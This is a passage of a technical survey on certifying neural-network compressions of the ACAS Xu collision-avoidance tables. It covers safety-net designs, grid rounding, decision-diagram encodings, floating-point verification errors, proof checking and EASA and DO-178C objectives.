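The ten properties from 2017 set no requirement for almost all of the ACAS Xu input space. The lookup table has an advisory for every state on its grid, so engineers can use the whole table as the specification instead. The claim to prove is then

for every state x in the table's range, network(x) = table(x),

where both sides are advisories. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, argue that an approval needs this stronger claim. The tables are part of the ACAS Xu standard, whereas the ten properties have no explicit link to it.

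None of the networks described so far satisfies the claim on its own. Damour and colleagues therefore add a safety net, a stored part of the table that overrides the network wherever the two may disagree, and verification has to find all of those places.

The table lists values only at its grid points, and an aircraft in flight is almost never exactly on one. A proof of agreement therefore needs a rule for the states between grid points, and its value as evidence depends on that rule.

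### Boxes between the grid points

Damour and colleagues cut the input space along the table's grid values, so that every box has grid points at its corners and none inside. They then proceed as follows:

1. They look up the table's advisories at the corners of a box.
2. A verifier works out which advisories the network could give anywhere in the box.
3. If all of these appear among the corner advisories, the box passes.
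4. If one does not, or the verifier cannot decide, the box and its table entries go into the safety net.
5. In flight, a check module first finds out whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entry. Otherwise it runs the network.

Step 2 began with DeepPoly, an abstract interpretation tool. DeepPoly overestimates the range of a network's outputs, so it can confirm that a box passes but not that it fails. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then checked the boxes that DeepPoly could not confirm. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for all 304,000 boxes, and the exact solvers took between 48 and 63 hours for the remainder, depending on the network. Most of the difficult boxes were in regions where ACAS Xu advises a turn, because the scores of competing advisories are close there.

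The 304,000 boxes cover only distance, bearing and relative heading. Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and assumed no vertical separation. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case because slower aircraft mostly get similar advice. That needs checking, because in one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found with the public networks, both aircraft were slower, at 111 and 390 feet per second. Covering all the speeds in the table would require 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, which would have taken the exact solvers eight to ten months at the 2021 rate. Verifiers are now so much faster that the full calculation looks feasible.

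Christensen and colleagues report that the two selected networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of states. These averages make the networks look better than they are, because at distances beyond 10,000 feet the table gives "clear of conflict" in 95% of states, which is easy to learn. Below 5,000 feet it does so in only 15% of states, and agreement fell as the distance shrank.

Christensen and colleagues also give the memory sizes from the 2021 study. One design used 122 MB for the networks and 162 kB for the safety net, and the other used 218 MB and 39 kB. The network figures look too high. Damour and colleagues describe the smaller design's networks as having five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. A network of that shape takes up 53 kB, so about 2,300 of them would fit into 122 MB, while the public ACAS Xu set has 45. The safety nets are small, but they cover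 only a single pair of speeds.

#### How strict the box rule is

In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, and a network passes only if it gives that advisory everywhere in the box. In the other 13%, it may give any of the corner advisories at any point. Suppose the table advises "strong left" at one isolated grid point and "clear of conflict" at all the points around it. Every box that touches the isolated point then has both advisories among its corners. A network that gives "clear of conflict" throughout these boxes would pass in all of them, so the system would no longer advise the turn, and the safety net would have no entry for it.

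Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's, but this rule proves somewhat less than that. An isolated advisory may be an unimportant artefact, but a regulator would want to know how many there are. Engineers could support the full claim with little extra computation by also running the network at every grid point and storing the mismatches.

The rule's advantage is that it covers continuous inputs, so the proof limits what the network can advise even though the network receives the aircraft's actual state without rounding. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) builds on the same hybrid design and argues that it would conform to the industry standard then in preparation.

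### Rounding every state to the grid

Like Bak and Tran, Jia and Rinard round each input before it enters the network, but they round to the nearest value on the table's grid. The network therefore never receives a state between grid points, so running it once on every grid point answers any question about its behaviour.

One test of this approach used a version of HCAS with four possible speeds for each aircraft. One network covers every combination of 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 relative headings and 4 × 4 speeds, or 860,672 states. On a single processor core, running all of these states took 0.384 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of 50 units and 0.866 seconds for one with seven layers of 100 units. Property 9 covers 60 of the states, and checking those took 0.002 seconds. The verifier ReluVal took 0.6 seconds to check the same property on the smaller network and 171 seconds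 on the larger one.

At these speeds, one core could also check a network against the tables in the published standard in three to eight minutes, since the five tables that Boniol and colleagues describe contain about 449 million states. The result is exact because the check can run the same program that will run in flight, whereas a verifier may make rounding errors of its own. For the result to carry over to the aircraft, the check would also need to run on the same kind of processor.

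Jia and Rinard point out that the grid used for rounding inputs can be finer than the table's. Halving every step would give about 20 million states per network, which would still take only 9 to 20 seconds to check. The table has no entries for the new states, so engineers could check safety properties there, such as the ten from 2017, but not agreement with the table.

An exhaustive run of this kind is a test that covers every case. That may help an applicant, because EASA anticipates testing as the method for showing that a trained model meets its requirements. With the box method, a regulator would also have to trust DeepPoly and two solvers.

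#### The 2026 safety nets

Jia and Rinard trained two networks that matched the table in 96.87% and 98.54% of states, and did not store corrections for the rest. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, combine rounding with a safety net, which stores every state in which the network and the table differ. To build it, they run each network at every grid point of HCAS and VCAS and compare its advisory with the table's. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point, checks the safety net, and runs the network if the state isn't there.

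A better network leaves fewer errors to store but may itself take up more space, so they looked for the best balance. They tried:

- 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers;
- 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200 units per layer;
- ReLU and two smoother alternatives, LeakyReLU and GELU;
- outputs that reproduce all the scores, or outputs that only pick out the best advisory.

Christensen and colleagues trained each combination five times. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 ReLU units gave the best results. For smaller networks, learning only the best advisory cut the median number of stored states by at least a factor of ten. Damour and colleagues had earlier found that networks trained on scores did better. Christensen and colleagues attributed the difference to the shape of the networks, since the earlier study tried learning only the best advisory on just one wide network designed for scores.

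The final HCAS networks have three hidden layers of 100 units and the VCAS networks have five.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |

The HCAS safety net holds about 7,500 of 2.15 million states, and the VCAS safety net holds about 810,000 of 36.5 million. Computing an advisory on a desktop processor takes 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, far less than the one second available.

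Christensen and colleagues suspect that many of the HCAS errors come from the jump in bearing between −180 and 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspected that the same jump caused a collision. A safety net corrects such errors at every grid point, provided the table is right. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove the jump and should make the safety net smaller.

For both HCAS and VCAS, the network and its safety net together take more memory than a plain list with one byte for each state's advisory. That list would take 2.05 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. A more compact file format could shrink the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB, but a list with four bits per state would need only 17.4 MiB. Christensen and colleagues conclude that HCAS is almost a thousand times smaller, but they compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that the full ACAS X tables need. This comparison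 overstates the savings, because the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller to begin with and these networks reproduce only the advisory, not the scores.

The neural network therefore saves no memory for these two research models, though it might for the full system, whose state space is far larger. Christensen and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of the method and warn against treating the sizes as an estimate for a certified ACAS X.

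### Whether the generalisation gap is zero

In objective LM-04, EASA asks for a guaranteed limit on the generalisation gap. Christensen and colleagues claim that with a safety net this gap is "identically zero by construction". They also claim that the same sweep over the grid satisfies LM-10, which covers the model's requirements, and, as a by-product, LM-14, which covers checking the promised bounds.

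The claim is correct if "error" means a difference from the table's advisory at the nearest grid point. The system can act only on grid points, Christensen and colleagues checked them all, and the safety net corrects every mismatch. The error is therefore zero both on the training data and in operation, whatever the mix of encounters. For HCAS networks of this size, this exhaustive check replaces the classical bound of 0.80 with zero and needs no confidence level.

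However, this result does not depend on how well the network learned. A network with random weights would also reach zero, but its safety net would have to contain most of the table. Christensen and colleagues accept this, and write that even their worst configuration remains certifiable. LM-04 concerns the generalisation of the learned model, so a regulator could object that the zero belongs to the combined system, though one could fairly reply that only the combined system will fly.

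EASA's Proposed Issue 03 may settle part of this question. It splits LM-04 into a bound the applicant derives before testing and one the applicant establishes afterwards. Christensen and colleagues claim only that their sweep provides the second, and concede that theoretical bounds for large networks are still too loose to serve as the first.

Of the three claims, the one about LM-10 is the strongest. If the requirement is to reproduce the table, a check of every entry leaves no part of the requirement untested. LM-14 adds little, because there is no promised figure left to check against new data. (Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for training, validation and testing, which departs from EASA's rule of separate data sets.)

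They also count LM-12 and LM-13, on stability and robustness, among the by-products, but the argument for this is weak. After rounding, a small disturbance either changes nothing or moves the state to a neighbouring grid point, where the advisory may be completely different. A sweep that checks each point separately cannot show whether "strong left" ever lies next to "strong right". Engineers could easily check this by comparing each grid point with its neighbours.

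#### What rounding does to an encounter

In their 2016 and 2018 papers, Julian and colleagues say that the table uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, which takes the scores from the closest grid point. Boniol and colleagues describe the same procedure for the standard's tables. Rounding therefore matches the way ACAS Xu looks up a state, and the agreement extends to every state between the grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe rounding as a deliberate departure from the original tables, which they say interpolate between grid points, but the two Julian papers they cite for this do not support it.

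The trouble is that the nearest grid point can be a long way from the actual encounter. The HCAS grid has 41 bearings spaced 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that moves the intruder sideways by

20,000 × 4.5 × π/180 ≈ 1,570 feet,

about three times the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. The distances on the grid are 2,000 feet apart in this region, which adds an error of up to 1,000 feet along the line of sight.

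Relative heading has the same 9-degree spacing. If two aircraft 20,000 feet apart approach each other at 200 feet per second each, they meet after about 50 seconds. In that time, a heading error of 4.5 degrees carries the intruder about another 780 feet to the side. An intruder that would pass about 2,350 feet away can therefore round to the same grid point as one on a direct collision course, and the system has to give both the same advisory.

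This error shrinks as the aircraft approach each other. At 2,000 feet, the same shift in bearing corresponds to only 157 feet, and the system re-evaluates the encounter every second. The table also performed well in simulation with nearest-neighbour lookup, which is why Jia and Rinard accept it. The standard's tables are coarse too. According to Boniol and colleagues, they have 39 values for each angle, so their steps are slightly wider than those in HCAS if the values are evenly spaced.

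The proof of agreement does not cover the effects of rounding, because the rounding is part of the specification. Whether 9-degree steps are fine enough is a validation question that requires simulations or proofs covering whole encounters.

Exact agreement with the table may even make the system less safe than the network alone. Julian and colleagues noticed in 2016 that the table's advisory regions look choppy because of the nearest-neighbour lookup, while the network's have smooth borders. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, their first large network had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.272 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. They attribute such gains to the network's better interpolation. A system that rounds its inputs and overrides every disagreement gives up this improvement in exchange for a specification that anyone can check. That is probably a good trade for certification,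 because the evidence for the improvement comes from simulation and the improvement was much smaller for the later set of 45 networks.

### Agreement on advisories is not agreement on scores

ACAS Xu chooses an advisory by averaging scores over several possible states. A network can therefore match the table's best advisory in every state and still issue the wrong one, because errors in its scores can change which advisory has the best average.

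| | Weight | "Clear of conflict" | "Strong left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| State B | 0.4 | −100 | −5 |
| Weighted average | | −40 | −2.6 |

The average favours "strong left" by a wide margin, because missing a real threat would be far worse than turning unnecessarily. But "clear of conflict" is the best advisory in the more likely state, so a system that stored only the best advisory for each state, and used the one for the more likely state, would give no warning.

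The final networks of Christensen and colleagues have this limitation because they learned only which advisory is best. The researchers state that dropping the scores leaves the system's behaviour at the grid points unchanged. This is true for HCAS and VCAS as they use them, with one intruder in a known state, but it would not be true for ACAS Xu.

Damour and colleagues chose networks that output scores, but their proof covers only the resulting advisories. The network could rank the advisories correctly in states A and B and still have scores so inaccurate that the average came out differently. Julian and colleagues had a related problem in 2018. Their asymmetric loss function had widened the gap between the networks' best and second-best scores, so when the system adjusted the scores in flight, the table's advisories changed much more than the networks' did. Networks that had closely matched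 the table matched it poorly after the adjustment.

A stronger specification would limit the error in every score. If each of the network's scores is within ε of the table's, each weighted average is too, because the weights add up to 1. At worst the best advisory loses ε and a rival gains ε, so the network picks the same advisory as the table whenever the table's best average leads by more than 2ε. Engineers could measure the largest error in the same sweep over the grid and store every state where the error exceeds ε. This would require a larger safety net, perhaps much larger, because a network can pick the right advisory even when its scores are quite inaccurate. Jia and Rinard report average score errors for their networks, but an average doesn't limit the error in each score.

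### Storing the table exactly without a network

A neural network may be the wrong tool if the goal is to reproduce the table's advisories. Boniol and colleagues compress the advisories without error using binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. Take the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)", with y as the first question. If y is false, the rule is false. Otherwise, it remains only to check whether x or z is true. The size of the diagram depends on the order of the questions.

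They build the diagrams for ACAS Xu in four steps:

1. They number the grid values of the six inputs and write the numbers in binary, which takes 30 bits per state. They use a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by a single bit, so that neighbouring states share more of the diagram.
2. For each of the five advisories, they build a diagram that answers "yes" for exactly those states in which the table gives that advisory.
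3. Software searches for a better order of questions. For the table that applies after "strong right", this cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.
4. They check that every state belongs to exactly one advisory. They can then leave out the largest of the five diagrams, because a state that fits none of the other four must belong to it.

A generator turns the result into about 1.5 million lines of C code. Boniol and colleagues ran this code on every entry of the tables and found no differences.

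Each of the five tables takes 944 MB, while the diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, or 11.9 MB in total. Part of the saving comes from dropping the scores, since a plain list with three bits per advisory would need only 168 MB for all five tables. The diagrams are still about one-fourteenth the size of that list, so they really compress the data, unlike the HCAS and VCAS safety nets.

Boniol and colleagues timed the largest diagram and the public neural networks on 10 million random states. The times below are in microseconds.

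| Platform | Diagram, average | Diagram, worst | Network, average | Network, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 0.45 | 2,640 | 1.58 | 3,010 |
| BeagleBone Green | 7.4 | 5,786 | 514 | 16,358 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 2.9 | 1,064 | 71.6 | 5,267 |
| RISC-V board | 5.4 | 404 | 279 | 4,574 |
| Kria KR260 | 3.1 | 188 | 199 | 1,400 |
| Programmable chip (FPGA) | 1.4 | 2.2 | – | – |

The network timings call for some caution, because the fastest desktop run reportedly took 9 nanoseconds, which is too short for about 13,000 multiplications. Both methods are still fast enough for a system that updates once a second. The very steady times on the FPGA are more useful for certification, where engineers have to show an upper limit on running time.

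#### Where the table breaks the 2017 properties

Engineers can also use the diagrams to check the table itself. They express a property's conditions as another diagram, combine it with the table's, and see whether any forbidden state remains. Boniol and colleagues did this for the ten properties from 2017. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold in all five tables, and property 8 holds in the one table to which it applies. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail in at least two tables.

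Some of these failures are hard to interpret. Properties 1 and 2 originally concerned scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked a different version. Katz and colleagues had proved property 5 for a single network. The new check extends it to every previous advisory, and property 5 fails only in the tables for "weak right" and "strong right". Still, the counterexamples are real entries in the tables. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, fails after a weak turn in either direction.

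An applicant who relies on both kinds of proof would therefore have to choose between them in some states. If a network obeys property 5 where the table does not, a safety net would detect the disagreement and revert to the table's advice, which violates the property. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the higher-level requirement should count as the truth. The table has the better claim at present because it is part of the standard, but its designers should explain each conflict.

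#### Whether there is still a case for the network

For encounters with one intruder whose position is well known, the diagrams seem better than a network with a safety net in almost every respect. They are exact, small and free of learned weights. An applicant could treat the code as ordinary software under DO-178C and would not need to argue about generalisation bounds. Nobody could review 1.5 million generated lines by eye, but a complete comparison with the table is stronger evidence than a review.

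Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cannot handle several intruders because they do not store scores. Without scores, the diagrams also cannot average over uncertain states. Adding the scores would take about 15 more bits per value and make the diagrams much larger. Boniol and colleagues suggest saving space by treating the large regions where the advisory never changes separately, but they have not yet tried this.

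The main argument for using a neural network is now that it can hold approximate scores for all five advisories in about 2.4 MB. Those scores are the part of the network's output that neither safety-net study has verified. For this argument to support a certification application, engineers would have to prove a limit on the score errors and show that the safety net needed to enforce that limit still fits in the aircraft's memory.

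## From the verified network to the installed software

Verifiers such as Reluplex and α,β-CROWN prove statements about a mathematical function, usually with exact real numbers. An aircraft runs compiled code, and its processor rounds the result of almost every operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again, because the next number the format can hold is 8 higher. The order of operations therefore matters, since (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can produce slightly different scores, and the programs can pick different advisories when two are almost tied.

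### What can change on the way to the aircraft

A trained network goes through several steps before it runs in flight, and each can alter its behaviour:

1. Engineers convert the model. They freeze the weights, delete the parts that only training needs and often save the result in another file format. The weights may lose digits, or the new file may scale the inputs differently.
2. They optimise it for the aircraft's computer, for example by switching to number formats that take less memory. Storing a weight in the 16-bit format bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%.
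3. They write or generate source code, and a compiler translates it. The compiler may reorder or merge operations, which changes the rounding.
4. The target processor runs the code, possibly with different mathematical libraries from those on the training computer. Some graphics processors do not even schedule their operations in a fixed order.

If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour, EASA requires the applicant to return to the learning stage and verify the model again. Later optimisations must preserve the model's behaviour within tolerances the applicant sets beforehand. Two examples EASA would allow are the choice of arithmetic and the use of Winograd algorithms, which speed up the convolution layers of image networks. Experiments with Winograd algorithms show how important those tolerances are.

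### Rounding errors that break a proved property

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that violate a property a verifier claims to have proved. They used small image classifiers and a verifier called MIPVerify. The property was robustness: no change to an image within a set limit per pixel alters its class. Their method has four steps:

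1. Start with an image for which MIPVerify has proved robustness.
2. Darken the image until the proof is about to fail. MIPVerify still reports robustness at this brightness, but not at a brightness lower by less than one part in ten million of the original.
3. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of this image that comes closest to changing class.
4. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keep those that bring the image closer to another class. Repeat up to 1,000 times, or until the real program changes its answer.

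They tried this on 32 images from each of two standard data sets, with five ways of running the same network.

| How the program computes convolutions | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
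| Graphics processor, library method | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of those, the variation from step 3 changed class in the real program without any random search. The attack succeeded most often against the Winograd algorithm, in half of its cases, although that algorithm computes the same function as the others in exact arithmetic.

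Verifiers that overestimate a network's range of outputs are harder to exploit, because the overestimate usually exceeds the rounding error. CROWN, the forerunner of α,β-CROWN, did not certify any of the borderline digit images. Jia and Rinard could still exploit it with a network they designed. CROWN proved that one unit in this network never switches on, but rounding errors switched it on in all five programs.

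#### What this means for a collision-avoidance network

An intruder's pilot cannot choose a distance to seven digits, but ordinary encounters still cross the borders between advisories. At most borders, rounding only shifts the advisory change by a tiny fraction of a foot, which is harmless. Rounding matters more for a claim that a network never gives a certain advisory, because a claim proved with no margin may be false for the installed code.

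Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving properties with a margin. Suppose the flight code computes every score to within E of its exact value. If a verifier proves that "clear of conflict" always scores worse than some other advisory by more than 2E, the flight code cannot choose it either. To find E, engineers can start from a standard result in numerical analysis. In single precision, the rounding error in a weighted sum of 50 terms is at most about three millionths of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Engineers then have to track these errors through all seven layers of weights, because the errors may grow along the way. This looks feasible for a network with 300 units.

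The margin must also cover the verifier's rounding errors. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming it only up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the verifier's error is smaller than the difference. It is sounder for the verifier to round every bound outwards, so that the bounds always contain the true value. Of the tools in the 2021 safety-net study, DeepPoly does this and Reluplex does not.

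The outward rounding must match the way the flight code calculates, so switching to a faster algorithm could invalidate the proof. Jia and Rinard later proposed running networks with rounded inputs on every possible rounded input, which avoids this problem.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complex programs and can have ordinary bugs as well as rounding errors. Jia and Rinard cite reports of incorrect results from both Reluplex and MIPVerify on large benchmarks. Some of Reluplex's errors were false counterexamples, which can be detected by running the network once on the reported input. The same check may resolve the conflict over property 2, which Reluplex refuted on one more network than the 2026 tools did. A false proof is more dangerous because it gives no input on which to check the result.

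Agreement between verifiers, like that of the three leading tools on ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition, gives some reassurance. But separate tools can share a weakness, such as mishandling rounding errors. A verifier that records its proofs in a form a simpler program can check would provide stronger evidence.

#### How a checkable proof works

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proofs that can be checked independently to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. These proofs rely on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear equations and inequalities. If such a system has no solution, some weighted sum of its equations and inequalities gives an obvious contradiction. The verifier has to find the weights, but a checker only has to compute the sum.

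The earlier toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, shows how this works. To prove that y never reaches 1.1, the verifier assumes that it does and splits on the sign of x. Write f₁ and f₂ for the outputs of the two units. When x is positive or zero, f₂ is 0 and the network satisfies

y − f₁ − f₂ = 0 and f₁ − x = 0.

The proof for this branch is the pair of weights (1, 1), which tells the checker to add the two equations as they stand:

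y − f₂ − x = 0.

But y is at least 1.1, f₂ is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.1 and cannot be zero, which makes the branch impossible. A second pair of weights rules out the branch in which x is negative.

A full proof is a tree with one fork for each split and a list of weights at the end of each branch. The checker needs no search or division to confirm that the two sides of every fork cover both states of a ReLU unit, that every tightened limit follows from an approved rule, and that every branch ends in a contradiction.

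#### Results on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou reported a proof in 113 of the 180 cases. These proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends in total. The checker rejected 77 of these ends, spread across 16 proofs. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, cvc5, then showed that all 77 branches were impossible, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Marabou's conclusions were therefore right, but about one proof in seven contained a numerical error.

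Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than finding them. The true overhead is probably higher, because the researchers switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record their steps. The checker also could not detect errors in the preprocessing step that ran before each proof began, because that step was not recorded.

The checker was itself a C++ program that rounded its results. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that its use of Farkas' lemma is valid, that its splits cover every case and that all eight of its rules for tightening limits are correct. They have not yet combined these results into a proof that the whole program never accepts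 a false claim.

Exact arithmetic made checking much slower. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the new checker averaged about 106 seconds and the old one 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the program easier to verify. They give no times for ACAS Xu, but if checking slowed by the same factor of about 2,100, a proof that takes the old checker a minute would take the new one a day and a half. That delay would be tolerable for a final check before approval, but not after every round of training.

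Proof size is also a problem, because the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this with abstraction, in which a verifier works on a simpler network that allows at least every output of the original. The complete proof must also show that the simplification is valid. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues for writing checkers in functional languages like Imandra's, where developers can both run a checker and prove it correct.

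Proof production also supports only some of Marabou's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). The same kind of proof could in principle work for α,β-CROWN, because its linear bounds are also weighted sums of equations and inequalities.

### What EASA asks of the installed network

Objectives IMP-04 to IMP-11 in Issue 02 cover the path from trained model to aircraft. EASA calls the version that runs in service the inference model.

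| Objective | What the applicant should do | Method EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation and validate its effect | Confirm that behaviour stays within tolerances; describe the tools and hardware involved |
| IMP-05 | Develop the model as software or hardware | Existing avionics standards, with new guidance for graphics processors |
| IMP-06 | Verify that these steps have not harmed the model's properties | List the properties, then use specific methods such as formal ones |
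| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training and verification platforms | Analyse differences such as mathematical libraries |
| IMP-08 | Measure the installed model's performance | Run the test data again and explain any differences |
| IMP-09 | Verify its stability | Cases with realistic sensor noise across the design domain |
| IMP-10 | Verify its robustness | Test cases, including inputs outside the domain |
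| IMP-11 | Verify it against its requirements | Tests on the target platform and with representative interfaces |

Of the objectives, IMP-06 most clearly calls for proofs, but repeating the original proof covers only part of it. Engineers can run a verifier on the converted weights within minutes, which would catch lost digits or a wrongly scaled input. To cover the compiled code as well, they need the margin described above or an exhaustive run on the aircraft's computer. An exhaustive run also helps with IMP-07, which EASA waives if the applicant verifies all the properties on the target platform.

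#### The safety-net study's claim to IMP-11

Christensen and colleagues claim that their sweep over the HCAS and VCAS grids satisfies IMP-11 as well as LM-10. But IMP-11 specifies where the tests must run, and the reported measurements come from a workstation with a high-end desktop processor and graphics card. The released networks are in the format of PyTorch, a machine learning library, and the safety net relies on a scientific Python library. An avionics version would need new code, so the applicant would have to satisfy IMP-04 to IMP-07 first.

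If the flight computer rounds differently from the workstation and this reverses a near-tie between advisories at a grid point where the workstation found no mismatch, the network will give a wrong advisory that the safety net does not correct.

Engineers could prevent this by adding every state in which the network's best advisory leads by less than a safe margin, or by repeating the sweep on the flight computer. Repeating the sweep looks practical. On the slowest board that Boniol and colleagues tested, a public ACAS Xu network took 514 microseconds per state on average. At that rate, all 449 million states in the standard's tables would take less than three days.

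A sweep on the flight computer would cover the first of EASA's two test environments, the model on its target platform. The second is the model inside its subsystem, connected to realistic versions of the surrounding sensors and other equipment. Only tests in the second environment would reveal errors in units, timing or the rounding of a measured position to the grid, which a comparison of stored advisories cannot detect.

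### When a verifier needs qualification

DO-178C requires an applicant to qualify a tool if the tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means showing that the tool is reliable enough for that use. The companion standard DO-330 sets out the work required at each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. The level depends on what a faulty tool could do and on the software's development assurance level.

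| What a faulty tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the activity it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier that only helps engineers find counterexamples needs no qualification, because the engineers can check each counterexample themselves. It needs qualification once an applicant offers its proofs in place of tests or reviews. TQL-5 should be enough if the proofs replace only the checks that the verifier automates. If the proofs also justify dropping other work, software at levels A and B needs TQL-4. EASA does not yet accept learned components at those levels, so TQL-5 is the likely requirement for now.

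At TQL-5, the applicant must show that the tool does what the project needs, but need not supply its development records. This helps with university verifiers, which seldom have such records. But DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, accepts an analysis as formal only if it never declares a false property true. A verifier that does not account for rounding errors in its own calculations does not strictly meet this condition, no matter how many tests it passes.

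A proof checker could ease both problems. If the checker confirms every proof, the applicant has verified the verifier's output and needs to qualify only the checker, a much smaller program whose soundness researchers have already partly proved. The applicant could also switch to a faster verifier without qualifying it, if it writes proofs in the same format. Even Vibecheck, which researchers wrote with a coding agent, would be acceptable under those conditions.

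The applicant would still have to show that the problem given to the checker uses the installed weights and the approved requirement. The checked proof would also apply only to exact arithmetic, whereas a sweep on the flight computer would test the arithmetic that the computer actually performs. The sweep's only tool would be a short comparison program.

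## Claims about the training data

Checking the installed network at every grid point can show that it always gives the table's advisory, but not that the advisory is a good one. For most other learned components, engineers have no complete table to compare with.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, describe supervised learning as approximating a function f from pairs of the form

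(x, f(x) + δ)

where δ is an error of measurement or labelling. For a compressed ACAS Xu, f is the lookup table. Engineers can look up f(x) for any state, and δ is zero because the table's entry is the correct label by definition. For a network that finds runways in camera images, f would have to give the runway's true position in every image the camera might ever take. Nobody can write such a function down, so a verifier has nothing to compare the network with. Engineers have only a finite sample of images, some with wrong labels.

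The doubt about ACAS Xu's data is therefore that the table may give the wrong advice, while the camera's sample may not resemble the conditions the aircraft will meet in service.

### What the table inherits from its makers

The table's scores are optimal only within the model that produced them. Its makers had to decide:

- how the aircraft move and how the pilot responds (the ACAS X specification assumes a delay of up to five seconds and then an acceleration of a quarter of g for most advisories);
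- how likely an intruder is to climb, descend or turn;
- how much a near mid-air collision should cost compared with an alert or a reversal;
- where to put the grid points, which in ACAS Xa are 50 feet of altitude apart near the ownship but 4,000 feet apart at the edge.

A mistake in any of these choices goes into the table and every network that copies it. The makers of ACAS Xu also solved the vertical and horizontal problems separately because the combined problem was too large. Stroeve writes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the system therefore does not find the best manoeuvre in three dimensions.

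Outsiders can't easily review these decisions. The ACAS Xu standard defines 582 algorithms in 764 pages, but Stroeve points out that it omits the decision model and the rewards. RTCA distributes the resulting tables as 5 GB of data files. A reviewer can use them to check whether a network reproduces the tables, but not to find out why one turn scores better than another.

Julian and colleagues report that an early version of the table often interrupted its alerts with a premature "clear of conflict", so the designers updated its values, and later networks were trained on the new version.

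### Comparing a table with provably safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a real table against the geometry of collisions. They worked with the FAA's development team on version 13 of ACAS Xa, which advises only climbs and descents. Their method has four steps:

1. They work out where each advisory is safe. For an advisory to climb, they take the lowest path that a compliant ownship could follow. Let H(t) be its height at time t, v its initial vertical speed and a the minimum acceleration. Then H(t) = vt + at²/2 until the ownship reaches the advised rate, after which the path is a straight line. If the intruder starts at distance r and height h and the aircraft close at speed c, the advisory is safe when, for every t ≥ 0, either |r − ct| > 500 feet or h < H(t) − 100 feet. (Vertical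 speeds here are relative to the intruder.)
2. They prove with a theorem prover that if every advisory meets its condition, no near mid-air collision ever occurs. The model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion.
3. They rewrite the condition as plain arithmetic, without "for every t", and prove that the two versions are equivalent.
4. They evaluate the arithmetic version for the table's advisory at each of 648,591,384,375 grid points.

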